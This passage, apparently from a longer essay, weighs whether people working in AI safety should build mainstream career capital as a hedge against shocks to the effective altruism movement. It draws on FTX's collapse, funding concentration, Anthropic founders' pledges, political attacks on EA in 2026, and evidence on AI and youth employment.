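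Mainstream experience can also lead people into influential roles in AI safety. Todd told the 80,000 Hours podcast about Jess Whittlestone, an Oxford philosophy student who tried several paths and went to work on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team. She then moved into AI ethics and policy, and became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She had not left AI safety to prepare for it, so her case is little evidence of how many people who do so return.

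Adekoya and colleagues also doubt that anyone can measure the career capital that outside jobs are supposed to build. It has no common unit like money, because a degree or a set of contacts opens some careers and not others. If one job offers more capital and another does more good immediately, choosing between them requires a way to convert one into the other, which nobody has. They conclude that the idea is useful for thinking through particular options but misleading as a general rule. They also see advantages in outside jobs, since other employers pay for the training, and people who can't get EA jobs may feel less frustrated if the community respects the alternative.

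In the 2020 EA Survey, about two people prioritised career capital for every one who prioritised immediate impact. Todd guessed that the community was using only 1–2% of the total value of its members' present and future labour, which he thought could be a reason to shift a little towards immediate impact. He added that young people with great opportunities to build career capital should take them if doing so would increase their lifetime impact, whatever everyone else was doing.

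Another forum critic argued that the evidence supports neither building career capital first nor starting direct work immediately. The critic said that experienced people in EA generalise from their own careers, and that their confidence leads some people to put off good opportunities for direct work and others to start direct work too soon when they could easily have built skills first. The critic gave no examples of either. A commenter, who believed a language model had written the post, said their experience was the opposite, and that advisers were reluctant to give general advice because so much depended on the options available.

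The complaint about anecdotes also applies to both sides. ElliotT and Melchin each described one career, and the 80,000 Hours employee who replied to Ngo gave no numbers that an outsider could check.

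## What the disagreement turns on, and the evidence

Both sides are estimating the same few quantities: how likely a movement shock is, how much it would damage a career, how much of that damage outside capital would prevent, and what the outside capital costs to build. A break-even rule shows how these fit together. The rule and its figures are only an illustration and do not come from anyone quoted so far. The hedge pays if

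*p* × (*L* − *l*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a severe shock, *L* is the share of later career value a person would lose in the shock without outside capital, *l* is the share they would lose with it, and *c* is the share they give up to build it.

Suppose the chance of a shock is 30%, and that in a shock an unprepared person would lose 60% of the value of their later career and a prepared person 20%. Preparing then saves an expected 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, of career value. If it takes two years in which the person achieves nothing else, it uses up 5% of a 40-year career and is well worth doing. For someone with short AI timelines, who thinks only the next ten years count, the same two years use up 20%, so the hedge is not worth it.

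| Years that count | Cost of two years' preparation | Chance of a shock at which the hedge breaks even | Improvement in later work that repays the two years without any shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 25% | 11% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 25% |

Short horizons also leave less time for a shock to happen. A 30% chance of a shock spread evenly over 40 years is about 8.5% over ten years, which cuts the benefit from 12% to about 3%.

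*c* can also be negative, meaning that time outside increases what a person contributes over their career. If two years outside make someone 10% better at safety work for the remaining 38, they contribute about 4.5% more than if they had spent all 40 years on safety, even if no shock ever comes. If the investment argument is right, then, it settles the matter for most people with long horizons. Grantmakers and employers could test it with their own records by comparing people who looked equally promising as new graduates and then took different routes.

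The answer also depends on whether we count the loss to the worker or to AI safety as a cause. A worker has only one career and has rent to pay, so a hedge can be worthwhile even if it gives up more than it saves on average. The cause can spread risk across many people, and it gains little from a hedge that only helps a researcher get a job at a bank. For the cause, *L* − *l* is large only if outside capital lets people continue safety work, for example in a university or a government department. But a movement shock affects everyone at once, so the cause can't spread that risk as it can the risk of a single project failing.

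### Losing the money

The FTX collapse is the obvious place to look for *p* and *L*. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) gathered public figures on the movement almost a year afterwards:

- EA Funds, which pools donations and passes them on as grants, had gained donors year on year in every month from its founding in 2017 until December 2022. Donor numbers then fell about 10% below the previous year's in early 2023 and about 20% below by September.
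- New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by about 70%.
- The movement's newsletter had been gaining an average of 289 subscribers a month. It began losing about 153.
- The number of people logging in to the EA Forum had grown 143% in the year to October 2022. By August 2023 it was the same as a year earlier.

Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that the collapse had done real damage, and said that new pledges had dropped sharply in mid-November. But he thought the comparison overstated the damage, because the board responsible for Giving What We Can had told it to pause its campaigns, as part of the legal response to the crisis, at the time of year when people are most likely to pledge. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the forum, and many other EA organisations had also cut back their outreach. Several figures at 80,000 Hours, which has a large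 outreach team, dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter. Others blamed inflation and the fall in cryptocurrency prices, but the post's author replied that both had begun well before November 2022 and could hardly explain why people spent less time on a forum.

Reduced outreach probably explains a good part of the fall in pledges and newsletter subscriptions, and that part would be easier to reverse. A CEA analysis found that growth in the number of new people the movement reached slowed from 73% in 2022 to 30% in 2023, a much milder change than the fall in pledges.

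None of these figures shows what happened to people's jobs. Small donors also pay for little AI safety work. The Long-Term Future Fund, the part of EA Funds that supports such work, received about $2.2 million in the first nine months of 2023, whereas Coefficient Giving's technical safety team evaluated more than $140 million in grants in 2025. The right study would follow the people whose salaries depended on the FTX Future Fund, which had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022, and record their work and pay one and three years after the fund collapsed. Comparing those who had outside experience with those who didn't would estimate *L* and *l* directly, although the two groups might also differ in ability.

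The chance of another shock is harder to estimate. EA has lost one of its largest donors once in about 17 years, and one event is consistent with a wide range of values for *p*. The movement survived that loss because another very large donor remained. If a worker sets *p* at 30% based on FTX's collapse, *L* should describe a shock of that size, not the end of the whole movement.

Todd estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came through Coefficient Giving from Good Ventures, the foundation of the remaining donor, Moskovitz, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many right-leaning think tanks and organisations linked to the rationalist community. Such a change of strategy can be a severe shock for people who lose their jobs, even if Moskovitz does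 not go bankrupt.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, could provide a second, far larger source of money. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. When investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, those pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given. The company went public on 19 November 2026. It ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026).

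Before the offering, an Anthropic employee warned on the EA Forum against making hard-to-reverse career decisions that depended on it. Another commenter recalled that people had quit well-paid jobs to found AI safety organisations when the FTX money appeared. When it vanished a few months later, more people were competing for the same funds as before. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made such costly choices, but stressed that Anthropic is not FTX.

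The offering has now happened, but much of the warning still applies. The pledges are not legally binding, and their value moves with the share price. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Terrats (December 2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and later recovered. The donors may prefer causes other than AI safety. The money also has to pass through the few people who can judge grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had only three grant investigators in late 2025. A graduate who turns down an outside job in 2026, counting on the wealth of Anthropic's founders, may wait years before any of it funds a salary.

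The amount of stock the founders and employees have irrevocably given to charities or charitable funds would be a better guide than the share price. For an individual worker, the most useful figures are the share of an employer's income that comes from its largest funder and the number of months it could last without that funder. A job applicant can ask for both at an interview.

### Losing the good name

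The FTX scandal hurt EA's reputation most among EA's own members. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, surveyed the community with CEA in December 2022. Average satisfaction had fallen by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. About 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate with EA because of the crisis.

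Few outsiders associated EA with FTX. When Rethink Priorities interviewed university students between November 2022 and February 2023, only 13 of the 233 who had heard of EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In a survey of the American public in early 2023, about 99% of those who knew of EA did not mention FTX, and their attitudes to the movement were still positive overall. The few who knew about both thought much less of EA, though the estimate is very uncertain.

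These results are reassuring about the general public, but they don't measure the views of people who hire for government departments or machine learning teams. A forum commenter asked whether anyone had surveyed the Bay Area technology scene, machine learning researchers or academics at leading universities, who are more likely to have heard of EA and to have an opinion of it. CEA knew of no plans to do so. The forum thread on outside employers, *How do employers not affiliated with effective altruism regard experience*, dates from July 2022, four months before the collapse.

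By September 2026, far more people were likely to have heard of EA. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reported in mid-September that senior Trump administration figures had begun to attack it. Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) described an official campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

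Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, argue that attacking EA has become a way for opponents of AI regulation to discredit worries about AI before they lead to laws. This may not be working, since a Politico poll they cite found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Concern about AI risk can therefore gain support while the EA label becomes a liability, and credentials without that label would be most useful in this situation.

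The attacks also link the risk to EA's reputation with the risk to its money. A week after Gold's article, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the president's allies were attacking Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that EA's next large donors come from. A government that wanted to damage both EA's reputation and its funding could do so at once, and a worker who treats the two risks as separate will underestimate the chance of both happening together.

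### Jobs that people lost, and one that someone got

The attacks bear on the case for hedging only if employers act on them, and few such cases are public. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* described anger at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. Employees reportedly feared that his ties to EA would compromise the agency's objectivity. In the forum discussion *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, one reader doubted that the anonymous sources worked at NIST.

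Christiano was appointed head of AI safety the following month, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Phib, 2024). The announcement listed his doctorate from Berkeley, his degree from MIT and his work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. Those credentials may well have outweighed the EA connection. But the commerce secretary also backed him, and very few people have a CV like his.

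Two years later, under a different president, a strong CV was not enough for Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department chose him to lead the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then replaced him before he had finished onboarding. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go another way. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost the position after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

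The reported objection was to Anthropic, not EA. That makes the case a bigger problem for the hedge, because a job at a leading AI company is about the best mainstream credential in the field. A credential that helps someone under one government can disqualify them under the next. Anyone preparing for a policy career might therefore want one that neither party objects to.

A less senior example comes from *On owning our EA affiliation*, in which a full-time organiser for EA Switzerland says that working for an EA organisation was part of the reason they once failed to get a job. Some people, especially in policy, also declined to speak at or advertise the organiser's events for fear of bad publicity. The same post describes an AI governance organisation that had always been open about its founders' EA ties and its funding from Open Philanthropy. When OpenAI's board tried and failed to dismiss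 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many people blamed EA, the organisation's outside contacts asked it to explain what was going on rather than turning against it.

Some people avoid the risk by keeping their connection to EA private. *Should I Be Public About Effective Altruism?* is by a former civil servant who now works for an EA-aligned organisation and kept the connection off their public profile for most of their career. This takes almost no effort compared with a two-year detour, but someone whose only employer has "effective altruism" in its name can't do it. A recruiter who discovers the connection may also think the candidate was deliberately hiding it.

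These cases show that EA ties can matter to an employer, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers could send employers pairs of applications that are identical except that one candidate worked for an EA organisation and the other for an equally obscure charity, and compare how often each type is invited to interview. They would need to test government, industry and universities separately, and ideally repeat the experiment after the next scandal.

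### Whether the fallback survives the same shock

Mainstream career capital is no hedge against a shock to the effective altruism movement if the same shock removes the funding for it. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, a mainstream credential, in October 2022. The FTX Future Fund had promised to pay for it. Howcroft (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, that the $158,000 grant had not arrived when FTX failed. Kettnaker's college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

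Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities who had received Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each. Many of them presumably kept their positions, so Kettnaker's case shouldn't be taken as typical. Some who had been paid faced possible demands to return the money, and one American student was trying to give back a grant of more than $150,000 before anyone asked for it.

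Journalism has a similar arrangement. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries, according to *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical article in the Washington Examiner. The center's funders include Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund. If those donors disappear, a reporter who has finished the fellowship still has a famous outlet on their CV, but one who is halfway through may lose the salary. Critics can use the source of the money against both reporters, as the article shows.

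So whether a credential works as a hedge depends less on the name of the institution than on who funds it and whether the person finishes before the funding stops. A doctorate on a university or government scholarship is a hedge from the start, while one on an EA grant becomes a hedge only once the student has graduated. Even students with the safer funding face the shortage of academic posts that Miller warned about.

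A job at Anthropic is harder to classify. The salary comes from customers and investors, so it would survive the failure of any EA donor. But the forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and that many early and senior employees identify as effective altruists or used to work for EA organisations. The job therefore hedges against a loss of EA funding much better than against a political attack on EA.

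Ordinary graduate jobs don't depend on EA's donors, but they are exposed to AI. In *How not to lose your job to AI*, 80,000 Hours guesses that entry-level jobs in finance, technology, law and government will struggle, though starting wages could rise for a while. It recommends saving more money and avoiding long training periods and routine office work. That counts against much of the conventional hedge, which consists largely of long degrees and junior office jobs. The advice to save fits the hedge much better, because savings hold their value whether the trouble starts in EA or in the job market.

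The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

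The studies measure different things in different countries, so they may conflict less than they seem to. Employers who stop recruiting juniors but keep their existing staff would produce both the French and the American results. The Canadian figures show that a weak job market can look like an effect of AI. Tracking vacancies and hiring by age and experience through a recovery would help to separate the two.

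If the French pattern holds, it favours getting outside experience early and keeping it current, because newcomers are the ones who have trouble getting in. Anyone who plans to start an ordinary career only after a shock would be poorly placed. The engineer who expected to return to software after ten years in AI safety would have old experience, and might have to compete for junior work that companies no longer hire people to do.

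How well ordinary jobs protect people against a shock to EA may depend on how AI develops. If AI advances quickly, junior office jobs may become scarce, but Anthropic's donors will probably be rich and safety organisations will be hiring. If AI disappoints and AI companies' share prices collapse, these donors will have less to give, but employers will still need people for work that AI has failed to take over. Ordinary jobs would then be a fairly good hedge against a fall in EA's funding, except in technology companies, which would be cutting staff at the same time. They would be a much worse hedge against a political attack on EA during rapid AI progress, when safety jobs and junior office jobs could both be hard to find.
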